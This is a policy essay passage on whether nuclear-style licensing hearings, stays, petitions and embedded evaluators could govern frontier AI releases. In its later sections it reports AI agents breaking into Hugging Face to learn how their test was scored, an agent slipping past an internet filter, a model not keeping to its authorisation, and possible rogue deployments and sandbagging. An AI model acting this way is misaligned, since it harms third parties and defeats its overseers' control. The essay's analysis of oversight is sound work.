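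It should be possible to fill ten posts, because judges need only recognise whether someone else made a serious attempt to bring out a model's capabilities. They don't need to be able to do this themselves, which is the rarest skill in the field. A statistician can tell whether 50 test runs support a conclusion, and a biologist can tell whether a quiz about viruses measures laboratory skill. A board hearing a biological weapons case could consist of a lawyer, an evaluation specialist and a biologist, with a statistician as technical interrogator.

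Part-time judges would also be useful because AI testing changes faster than reactor physics. Someone who stopped testing models two years ago may not know the current ways of getting round a safeguard, but an academic who judges for a third of the year can keep up with research for the rest.

Federal law bars officials from deciding matters in which they have a financial interest. An AI agency would have to apply this rule to shares in a developer's rivals, investors and chip suppliers as well. It should also make judges disclose ties to campaign groups, since a developer could fairly object to a judge who had called for a ban on its product. A single fixed term would stop judges from worrying about reappointment, though they might still think about future jobs in the industry.

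### A standard that the developer can rewrite

Even good judges need a standard to apply. The NRC's new pleading rule requires petitioners to identify the legal requirement behind each contention, but someone challenging an AI model could often cite only the developer's own safety framework.

Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is arguably reasonable, since a careful company that stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones. But a board could not rely much on a framework that the company can rewrite in this way.

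Suppose a board could enforce the policy, and a critic claimed that Anthropic was developing a model without adequate safeguards. In January 2026 the critic could have cited the pledge, and the dispute would have been about the safeguards. In March Anthropic could have answered that it had no significant lead. The board would then have had to compare Anthropic's models with those of OpenAI and Google, which were not parties to the dispute and whose unreleased work the board couldn't see.

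A board could hold a developer to the version of its safety framework in force when it applied, which would at least prevent a rewrite in the middle of a case. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a material change and their reasons within 30 days, but they don't need anyone's approval. Reactor operators need approval for some changes. To change its technical specifications (the operating limits in its licence), an operator must apply for a licence amendment, and neighbours can request a hearing on it.

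Enforcing voluntary promises would also encourage developers to promise less, or to word their promises as tentatively as DeepMind does. Having an agency write the standard is more reliable, but people have long disagreed about how detailed safety rules should be.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 fire at Windscale. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the regulator sets goals and companies work out how to meet them, because companies know the technology best and detailed rules can fall behind in a fast-changing industry. AI changes faster than most industries, so the argument fits it well. But a goal such as "acceptably safe" would give a hearing board little basis for a decision, so its three judges would be making national policy one model at a time.

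An agency could keep the goal general and write detailed rules for the evidence. It could require developers to make a minimum effort to draw out dangerous abilities, have someone outside the organization repeat the key tests, and record every failed run. These rules would need regular updates, but a board could tell whether a developer had followed them.

### From test results to confidence

A frontier safety case might conclude that releasing a model doesn't pose an unacceptable cyber risk. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ask how sure anyone can be that such a claim is true, and compare it to a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20, it makes sense to have 95% confidence in the next one, but frontier safety cases have no comparable record.

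The researchers therefore tried to build up a figure from the parts of an argument. They took a small piece of a case that a model couldn't help much with cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. To have 95% confidence in the whole piece, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. They reached this result in two ways:

- Multiplying the seven probabilities gives 0.993⁷, or about 0.95.
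- Adding up the doubts gives seven times 0.7%, or about 5%, which again leaves about 95%.

If confidence in each component were 95%, confidence in the whole would fall to about 70% by the first method and 65% by the second. A full safety case has many more components, and with 70 of them, each would need about 99.93% confidence. Some components are predictions, such as that nobody will find a much better way to prompt the model next year, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify even 99.3% confidence in that.

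The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument fails if any one fails. Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. Two arguments that each had an 80% chance of being sound would together give 96% confidence if their errors were unrelated. With AI, the errors would often be related. For example, a model that deliberately did badly on tests could undermine both arguments at once.

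To estimate the component figures, Barrett and colleagues experimented with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. They used language models in place of the experts, which made the process easier to repeat and inspect. Repeatable estimates can still be wrong, and a board relying on them would be using language models to judge how far to trust a language model. The researchers conclude that putting numbers on confidence is difficult, but that trying to do it can improve a safety case. They know of no standard guidelines on which method a frontier developer should use.

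The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a target of a yearly chance of disaster below one in ten million, and even 95% confidence in a developer's safety argument would be far too little to meet it. Suppose the developer's model meets the target if the argument is sound, but has a one in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster if the argument is unsound. A 5% chance that the argument is unsound then adds a yearly risk of one in 20,000, which is 500 times the target.

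More testing doesn't solve this. If a model behaves safely in 300 independent runs, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. To show a rate below one in ten million at the same confidence level, the developer would need about 30 million runs without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those tested.

Some safety engineers think developers are relying on the wrong kind of evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that in many frontier safety cases, developers call a system safe because they couldn't find a problem when it was ready to deploy. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that tests are only one step in the argument for its safety. They want evidence from a model's whole life, including how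 the developer trained it and why managers approved risky design choices. A board could examine much of this, but good practice is weaker evidence of safety at an AI developer than at a reactor, because nobody knows which training methods reliably produce a safe model.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believed. Habli and colleagues cite the Royal Air Force Nimrod lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed a plane with such a long service record must be safe.

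### What a board could still decide

A board could find a safety case inadequate even if it couldn't calculate the risk. The easiest ruling would be that the application left out something the law required, because the judges wouldn't need a theory of how confident to be in a safety case.

The board could judge contradictions nearly as easily. A developer might claim that its testers used the strongest prompts available, while its own records show that they stopped using one after it raised the model's score. Or its safety case might cover use by a few hundred researchers when the developer plans to give the model to all its staff. The board could also reject a claim that was stronger than the evidence for it, such as a failure rate below one in 1,000 based on 300 runs without a failure.

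Judges are also used to deciding whether someone has breached a commitment. If a developer promised in its framework that outside testing would happen before release, and the testers started a week afterwards, the developer broke its promise. The board might still have to decide whether the breach affected safety. An agency could avoid that argument by making certain steps compulsory.

A developer could pass all of these checks with a complete and consistent file and still release a dangerous model. A challenger might then argue that the tests don't justify the developer's confidence, and the outcome could depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer had to show a very low risk of mass death, an honest board might have to refuse every model with dangerous abilities, because nobody can yet show that the risk is that low. If the challenger had to prove that the model was dangerous,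 the board would approve nearly all such models.

Congress would have to make that choice when it wrote the law, and it could vary the burden with the model. For a model well below every danger threshold, the developer might only have to show that it followed the required tests. For a model past a threshold, the developer would have to persuade the board that its safeguards work against a capable attacker. If the board was only partly persuaded, it could limit the model to vetted users until the developer repeated the disputed tests.

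## Hearing schedules and the pace of AI releases

A ruling on a safety case is much less useful if the developer has already replaced the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. Opponents of a new reactor get 60 days just to file their objections.

The NRC has recently made its hearings much faster. Even the fastest would still take longer than the time between two AI releases, but nuclear law also provides ways to handle a dispute before or after the licensing decision, so the licence doesn't have to wait.

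### The NRC's new timetable

The hearing rule that the NRC published on 3 November 2026 sorts most licensing cases into three tracks and applies to cases the agency announces from 3 December. Each hearing notice must state a "Standard Hearing Completion Date". *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), written for investors, gives the number of days from the notice to that date on each track.

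| | Standard | Focused | Expedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A new reactor without an approved design | A licence renewal, most amendments, or another reactor of a type already built | A small increase in a reactor's power |
| Time to request a hearing | 60 days | 45 days | 30 days |
| Standard Hearing Completion Date | Day 262 | Day 217 | Day 147 to 162 |
| Expected length of the whole case | 11 to 13.5 months | 11 to 13.5 months | Under six months |

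If answers and replies take as long as they did under the old rules, the 262 days of a Standard case consist of 60 for the petition, 25 for answers, seven for the reply, 35 for the ruling on admission, and 135 for hearing and deciding the admitted contentions. National Law Review's figure of 11 to 13.5 months presumably also covers an appeal to the Commission. A board can extend its deadlines only in extraordinary circumstances.

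The old model schedule allowed about nine months for the evidentiary phase, and Gayed quotes the NRC admitting that the average case took substantially longer. The new schedule allows three and a half to four and a half months. The phase used to start after the staff's review. It now starts as soon as the board admits a contention, unless the staff can't yet take a position or a party plans to seek dismissal or a ruling without a hearing.

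The exception for the staff could weaken the NRC's promise that hearings will finish no later than the staff's review. The staff will probably take longest to reach a position on a design that nobody has licensed before, and opponents are also most likely to want a hearing on such a design.

The NRC now expects to save $67.4 million over five years, up from the $51.7 million it estimated for the March proposal.

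### When an objection comes late

A hearing can continue past the completion date, but anyone who raises a new issue after that date must meet the NRC's standard for reopening a closed record. Under section 2.326 of the NRC's rules, the challenger must show, with sworn statements from experts, that the issue is significant for safety or the environment and that the new evidence is likely to change the result. For an ordinary contention, the challenger has to show only a genuine dispute worth hearing.

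This matters because the staff may take 18 months to review a new reactor, and day 262 falls in the ninth month. The groups that challenged the Oconee plant based their contentions on the staff's draft environmental review. If a similar draft came out in the tenth month of a Standard case, an objection to it that raised a new issue would face the harder test.

The NRC says it wants to keep late challenges from delaying licences unnecessarily. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares details on proposed rules to streamline hearing timelines* reports that under the March proposal, contentions filed after the initial deadline would follow faster schedules, and filing one would not by itself hold up a licensing decision. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance supported strict screening of contentions filed after the record closes, to exclude those that would not significantly improve the review.

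Gayed describes the final rule as "a clock, not a higher wall". That is fair for the initial petition, because the rule doesn't change the standing requirements or the basic test for contentions. But the rule does make it harder for someone who learns of a problem in the tenth month to raise it.

A hearing can also go too fast to be fair. In April 1984 a federal judge temporarily stopped a hearing on low-power operation at Shoreham after New York State and Suffolk County complained that the NRC's accelerated schedule gave them too little time to prepare. The Commission then withdrew the schedule. The new deadlines are much longer and would probably survive a similar complaint. An AI agency that tried to finish a hearing in the 60 days between two model releases would be more vulnerable to such a challenge.

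### GPT-6 Astra on the expedited track

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after it first warned that the model might be unusually dangerous. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level for cyber capability in its safety framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It confirmed on 1 September in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, and began giving selected customers access on 3 September.

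Suppose a law had required a licence for Astra, with hearings on the NRC's Expedited track, and the agency had published its notice on the day of OpenAI's warning.

| Date | Day | OpenAI | The hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2026 | 0 | Says it can't rule out Critical | The agency publishes the notice |
| 1 September | 25 | Confirms Critical | Challengers are still writing petitions |
| 3 September | 27 | Begins the release | Challengers are still writing petitions |
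| 6 September | 30 | | Petitions are due |
| 7 November | 92 | | The board decides whether to admit a contention |
| 1 to 16 January 2027 | 147 to 162 | | Standard Hearing Completion Date |

The November date assumes 25 days for answers, seven for a reply and 30 for the board's ruling. Either OpenAI would have had to hold Astra back for about four more months, or the board would have admitted its first contention two months after customers started using the model.

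The Expedited track is also wrong for Astra, because the NRC reserves it for simple changes and Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. The Standard track would have run to 26 April 2027.

If the notice for Opus 5 had appeared on its release day, petitions on the Standard track would have been due the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. By the completion date in April 2027, a company releasing a model every 60 days would have released four successors. A single gap between two models doesn't establish a trend, but even at half that pace the company would have released two.

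Replacing a model doesn't necessarily end the dispute over it, since companies often keep the older model available and the new one may have the same weakness. An AI law could let a contention carry over to the successor if the developer relied on the same tests or arguments for both. Otherwise a developer could avoid an unfavorable ruling by releasing nearly the same model as a new version.

A hearing timed to a model's release would also come too late to cover its earlier use inside the company. OpenAI was already using Astra internally on 7 August, when it paused the work that did not meet its strengthened controls. The model at the centre of the Hugging Face breach was also unreleased. To precede internal use, the notice would have to appear when a developer planned or started training.

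Reactor companies do something similar when they apply for a construction permit years before operation. At the equivalent stage, an AI challenger could contest how the developer meant to isolate the model, what it planned to test and what result would make it stop. Nobody could yet contest a claim about the finished model's abilities. The hearing could run during the months of training, as an NRC hearing runs alongside the staff's review. Developers would, however, have to announce training runs that they now keep secret.

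### Settling common questions once

The NRC often settles a question for many reactors in a single regulation. It can certify a reactor design by regulation after public comment, and later applicants can use the design without defending it again. The Supreme Court accepted the general method in *Baltimore Gas & Electric*, where the NRC had adopted one rule for counting the environmental effects of nuclear waste in every licensing case.

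The National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026) describes a rule, effective 26 May 2026, for which the NRC examined 119 environmental issues that new reactors raise. For 100 of them, it concluded that the harm would be small, or the effect beneficial, at any project within stated limits, such as noise below 65 decibels. Another 17 still need a separate analysis for each project, and the NRC set aside the last two, on electromagnetic fields, because the science is uncertain. An applicant can rely on the general findings for the 100 issues unless its project exceeds the limits or there is "new and significant information".

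Such general findings can also affect how quickly a case moves. The National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* explains that since 29 April 2026 more kinds of NRC decisions have been excluded from environmental assessment, including some changes to fire protection, emergency planning and cybersecurity at licensed plants. The NRC says the requirements for licensees are unchanged. But an application goes on the Expedited track, where challengers have the least time, if it qualifies for an exclusion and relies on an earlier NRC approval that settles the relevant issues.

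The method avoids repetition, but a mistake affects every case that depends on the rule. In 2012 a federal appeals court threw out the NRC's general finding on storing spent fuel after reactors close, accepting an argument that opponents had lost at individual plants. For about two years, while it wrote a replacement, the agency held back final decisions on licences that depended on the finding.

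Critics could contest an AI developer's safety framework when the company adopts or changes it. That hearing could last a year without delaying any particular model, and it could cover where to set the danger thresholds, which a critic might be unable to dispute later. The developer would have to keep the framework stable long enough to get a ruling. Anthropic's February rewrite of its framework shows why the law might need to require approval before major changes take effect.

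An agency could also approve a family of models. A finding about Opus 5 would then cover Opus 5.5 if the new model stayed within agreed limits, much as DeepMind meant its safety case to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors. Those limits would be hard to choose, because nobody can reliably predict a model's dangerous skills from its size or training cost the way an engineer can predict a reactor's noise or water use from its design. The limits would have to be test results, and critics may doubt those tests.

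OpenAI first treated a newly launched model as High in cyber capability, one level below Critical, in February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Astra reached Critical seven months later. An approval based on the February model should not have covered Astra, even if OpenAI had given both models the same name.

General rulings on test methods look more durable. A board could decide once how many attempts a developer must make before claiming that a model lacks a skill, or how the developer must check for deliberate failure by the model. In later cases, challengers would only have to show that the developer had not followed the method or that new evidence had undermined the method.

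### Letting a change take effect before the hearing

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC let the plant's operator release radioactive krypton gas in 1980 without first holding a hearing local residents had requested. A federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Act entitled them to the hearing first. Congress changed the law in January 1983. The NRC can now let an amendment to a reactor's licence take effect while a hearing request is pending if it finds that the change involves "no significant hazards consideration".

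To make that finding, the NRC must conclude that the amendment would not:

- significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident it has already evaluated;
- create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident;
- significantly reduce a margin of safety.

The agency makes this finding for nearly all the amendments it grants to operating reactors, which is one reason hearings seldom delay them. A challenger who later wins can still get the amendment changed or reversed, though the utility may have already done the work. Challengers can't ask a licensing board to review the finding itself.

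Intervenors have sometimes succeeded in court. In 1986 an appeals court ruled that the NRC should have held a hearing before it let PG&E store spent fuel more densely at Diablo Canyon. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace had warned that the new racks might collide in an earthquake, a kind of accident that the old arrangement didn't present. The group got its hearing, but the board then approved the racks.

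An AI agency could use the same three questions for updates. Updates that lower computing costs or improve translation would seldom need to wait, but newly allowing a model to run programs on a company's servers might create the possibility of a different kind of accident. A model that moved up a danger level would normally fail on the first question. The developer would have to submit evidence for its answers, because the board could not judge a release's dangers from the label "minor update".

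A hearing after release is easier to justify for AI than for nuclear power, partly because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can restore the earlier version within hours, while a utility may need months to undo physical work. But reversal doesn't help people the model has already harmed, and it is impossible once the developer has published the weights. An AI statute should therefore require any hearing on publishing weights to take place before publication. It would also need to define internal updates carefully, since giving a model more access to the developer's systems can be as dangerous as releasing it.

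### Stopping a release in an emergency

A party that loses before a licensing board can ask for a stay, which keeps the decision from taking effect during an appeal. The party has ten days to apply under Section 2.342 of the NRC's code. The board or Commission considers whether the party is likely to win the appeal, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would harm the other parties, and where the public interest lies.

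Few nuclear opponents get a stay. A small chance of an accident during an appeal usually doesn't count as irreparable harm, and opponents who have just lost find it hard to show that they are likely to win on appeal. But courts sometimes intervene quickly. In August 1984 a federal appeals court stopped Diablo Canyon's first reactor from going to full power while it considered a challenge by San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace. The court lifted the stay that autumn and later upheld the licence.

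Stays suit AI better than the NRC's other procedures, at least in speed. A board could rule on an emergency stay request in a week or two. With Astra, a challenger could have quoted OpenAI's statement of 7 August and requested a stay before the release on 3 September. OpenAI could have answered that it planned to limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. A board might then have allowed the restricted version and stayed any broader release.

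Irreparable harm would be easier to show for published weights than it is for a reactor, because nobody can recall the copies. Likelihood of success would be harder to show, because the challenger would be asking for a stay before any test records were disclosed. An AI law could let the board read the disputed records privately before it ruled on the stay.

Federal courts often require the winner of a preliminary injunction to post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong. Almost no one except rival companies could post a bond large enough to cover a month of lost sales from a frontier model. It would be better to limit the stay to 14 days, with one extension if the board found that the challenger had a serious case. The board would still need to hold a hearing during the stay, because a two-week delay followed by an automatic release would change very little.

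### Asking the government to act after release

After the NRC licenses a reactor, section 2.206 of its regulations lets anyone ask the agency to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The petitioner doesn't need standing and can file at any time, but must give facts to support the request. NRC staff decide whether to act. The petitioner has no right to a hearing, and courts generally won't review a refusal because they treat it as an enforcement decision.

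In 2017 the NRC's inspector general reported that none of the 38 petitions filed in the previous four fiscal years had led to the order the petitioner asked for. This figure understates what petitions achieve, because the agency can correct a problem without issuing an order.

The evidence in one of the best-known petitions came, as at Comanche Peak, from an engineer who knew the plant. In August 1995 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, and a citizens' group told the NRC that the company had for years moved more hot fuel into the storage pool at its Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut than its licence allowed. The resulting investigation helped expose much wider failures at the site. All three Millstone reactors had shut down by the following spring, and Millstone 1 never restarted.

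A petition after release suits some objections to an AI model, because by then thousands of people can use the model and look for dangerous behaviour. They could show the agency a repeatable way to get past its safeguards, instead of guessing from a system card what might go wrong. Employees could do the same for models that their company uses only internally, if the law protected them from retaliation.

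This device could also work without licensing. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Department of Commerce could ask a judge to halt a model, but Congress could give anyone the right to petition the department to do so. The department would have to investigate a well-supported petition and give a reasoned answer within, say, 30 days. If courts could not review refusals, the department could reject every petition, repeating the NRC's weakest feature. Full review of every refusal would overwhelm the courts, so Congress could limit it to petitions with reproducible evidence of severe danger.

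### Can developers afford to wait?

Several developers paused some work in 2026 without an order from a board. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results its trainers want. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

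OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in a training run slipped past an internet filter on the 20th. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

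These pauses undercut the claim that a frontier developer can never stop, but they are weaker evidence that it could wait for a hearing. OpenAI's two-week pause in August was shorter than the 30 days the NRC allows for filing a petition on its fastest track, and the company could end it when it chose. The developers also paused in response to their own incidents or test results. A company may accept a delay when it believes something is wrong but fight the same delay when it thinks an outsider's objection is mistaken.

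A developer could lose its lead during a five-month hold. A rival that released a model every two months would release two in that time and win customers who might not come back. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone partly for this reason. The problem would shrink if every American developer faced the same rules, but delays would still be uneven because opponents would not challenge every model. A company could also use a weak contention to delay a competitor's launch. The process would not apply to foreign developers unless they wanted to sell in the United States.

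The harm from a hold also depends on what has to wait. If the hold covered only release, the developer would lose sales, but its researchers could keep using the model to build the next one, and the public would get no protection from accidents inside the company. A hold on internal use would provide that protection but also slow research, so the argument about foreign rivals is strongest against that kind of hold.

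That argument supports a short hold that ends on a set date unless the board extends it. A fixed date would give the developer a reason to delay handing over test records until the hold expires, so the countdown should stop whenever the developer misses a deadline for producing evidence.

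## Auditors and embedded evaluators as the alternative

An evaluator already working inside a developer can look for faults without waiting for a hearing notice. In March 2026, one METR employee took three weeks to find weaknesses in how Anthropic monitors its internal agents. If experts can find faults that quickly, an opponent at a hearing may add little except expense. Nuclear reactors are a good test of this because they have had both inspectors and opponents for decades.

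### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC's resident inspectors work full time at the plant they inspect. Section 50.70 of the agency's regulations requires the owner to give them an office and the same access as regular employees, and bars workers from warning one another that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors watch tests, read maintenance records and walk around the plant, and the NRC publishes their findings. They can stay at one site for at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

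Most of the problems they find are small, but they have missed at least one very large one. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate into the steel lid of the reactor vessel for years. When workers discovered the hole in March 2002, only a steel liner less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. The NRC's own review concluded that its staff had known of some warning signs and had not followed them up. In autumn 2001, staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but then let the owner wait until February. The agency's inspector general found that they did this largely to save the company money.

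An opponent would have had no reason to save the company money. But the plant already had its licence, so there was no hearing to join, and nobody outside the plant could have known about the hole.

### Advisers whom the agency can overrule

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has up to 15 members, mostly engineers and scientists who serve part-time. In 2020, when the NRC staff had nearly finished their own review of a small reactor designed by NuScale, the committee found a problem. Members worried that after certain accidents, water with too little boron could flow back into the core and restart the nuclear reaction, which boron normally suppresses. NuScale changed the design. The NRC was certifying the design by regulation, so no intervenor took part.

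The committee can only advise, and in the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission could also keep that advice secret. It tried to do so with the committee's 1956 report warning about the Fermi 1 reactor. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Burns, 2023) recounts that the commission refused to show the report to the state of Michigan and offered it to Congress's atomic energy committee only in confidence, an offer the congressional committee rejected. The commission released the full report that October, when it let opponents, including several unions, intervene in the case. By then it had already granted the construction permit, and the unions eventually lost in the Supreme Court.

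At Fermi 1, experts found the problem outside any adversarial process. The commission published their warning only once it faced opponents, and neither the experts nor the opponents stopped the reactor.

### The hearing that nobody has to ask for

Congress responded in 1957 by writing the advisory committee into law, making its reports public and creating the mandatory hearing. Senator Clinton Anderson, who introduced the bill, wanted the commission to "do its business out of doors, so to speak, where everyone can see it." His committee's staff expected an uncontested hearing to take about a day.

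At first the commission held these hearings for construction permits, operating licences and significant amendments. The applicant and the staff usually settled any safety issues beforehand. Harold Green, a former lawyer for the commission, later called the system an exercise in "time-consuming, expensive futility". In 1962 Congress limited the requirement to construction permits.

Bowen and colleagues describe the hearing held in December 2017 for two proposed reactors at Turkey Point in Florida. NRC staff had spent about 89,000 hours on the application and had finished their reviews a year earlier. The commissioners listened to about three hours of presentations and asked questions for about 90 minutes. Some of the questions were good. Commissioner Jeff Baran asked whether assuming one foot of sea-level rise was cautious enough, and how a site that was not in the first round of selection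 had ranked first in the second. But only the applicant and the staff were there to answer, and both wanted the licence approved.

The NRC's technical staff spent 5,591 hours on that hearing, at a cost of about $1.5 million, and the company may have spent a similar amount. Stephen Burns, who asked questions that day as a commissioner, later joined Bowen and Ponangi in urging Congress to abolish the mandatory hearing. The Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* takes the same position and quotes Dan Dorman, formerly the agency's most senior staff member, as saying he did not believe the formal process was necessary for safety.

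In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the mandatory hearing but turned it into a public meeting. In April it removed the requirement that whoever presided make environmental findings. Its *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) followed in June. The hearing now takes place about 30 days after docketing, before the staff have evaluated the application. A staff member runs it near the proposed site. After up to an hour of presentations, the public has up to three hours for comments and questions, at five minutes a turn. Staff answer what they can on the spot and address the rest in a written summary.

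Local residents benefit from this because they could not speak at the old hearing. But the Commission no longer uses the hearing to check the staff's work. TMIA's *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* objects that the new version produces no findings and binds nobody. That is right, though the Commission hardly used the power it had under the old version. Morgan Lewis notes that bills in both houses of Congress would end the hearing requirement.

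The advisory committee's success with NuScale suggests that reviewers who aren't opponents can find a serious fault if they have the expertise and enough time with the technical file. Commissioners asking questions for an afternoon are unlikely to find much, whatever powers they have. Embedded evaluators are much more like the committee, and they can also watch the developer's systems running.

### Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI

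The work at Anthropic was a pilot, and METR published an account of it on 26 March. Charnock and colleagues report that METR described one of the flaws as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic had good reason to cooperate, since it could fix its defences before anyone exploited the weakness.

The visit to OpenAI was more delicate, because OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their visit in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no payment. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice when the data turned out to be incomplete. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it gave them 1,196, selected by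 a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. They also received 1.2 million entries from the board, spoke with nine researchers in some depth, and used about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI supplied free.

Few intervenors could have paid for that much computing, and an intervenor who suspected the first transcripts were unrepresentative might have spent weeks arguing about it before a board. The evaluators substantially revised their report after each return visit. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, and that many had joined in even though they recognised it was outside their task.

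OpenAI had much more control over the questions. It set the dates the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. Most concerned what the agents had done and why. The questions left out the subjects an intervenor would have cared about most: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread, and whether the company's planned fixes would be enough.

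OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Its comments also led them to change some of the report's emphasis and tone. Readers can't compare the drafts to check whether these changes softened the findings.

The evaluators did the reading with help from AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The evaluators could not rule out that the model had misled them. A hearing would not have removed that problem, though an opponent could have asked to repeat the analysis with a different model.

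METR also gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study described in its *Progress Report* (2026). The study concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without human knowledge. METR reached this serious finding without an adversarial hearing, but it couldn't make any of the four companies explain in public why it was safe to carry on.

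### Whether the chief executives kept their promises

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic has largely done so for one organisation, METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says that a METR team has started work and will publish its risk assessments.

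According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing what the company removed.

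Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is looking at the kind of evidence that someone contesting the CB-2 finding on Claude Opus 5.5 would want, but it can't publish its conclusions unless Anthropic agrees.

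Accenture, a consulting firm, is also an evaluator, but its position is more awkward. Anthropic pays for its work directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

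OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He hopes this first phase will lead to more.

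OpenAI has therefore kept part of the promise so far. Its choice of Apollo Research is encouraging because Apollo had publicly criticised the limits of ordinary testing. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo benefits if developers accept this argument, but the incident did involve an unreleased model.

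### Audit laws and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond voluntary promises by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. The developers still choose the auditor. They must also describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

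Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. A compliance auditor might confirm that a developer had applied its own danger threshold correctly without asking whether the threshold was too high.

An audit need not delay anything either. In the most minimal voluntary review that Homewood and colleagues describe, one of the big accounting firms does the work, and the company announces only that a review took place and doesn't hold any release for the result. Their most thorough version would delay some actions until the company complied in key areas. They also cite research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, so part of the benefit may come before the audit begins.

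Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditors, but neither became law that year. SB 813 proposed letting the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, with some legal protection for certified developers if their models caused harm. Depp's fear that a company would cite its certificate to a jury in its defence applies directly to this plan. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and letting people report auditors' misconduct to that agency. This would make bad auditors easier to identify, but would not let an outsider contest a particular audit.

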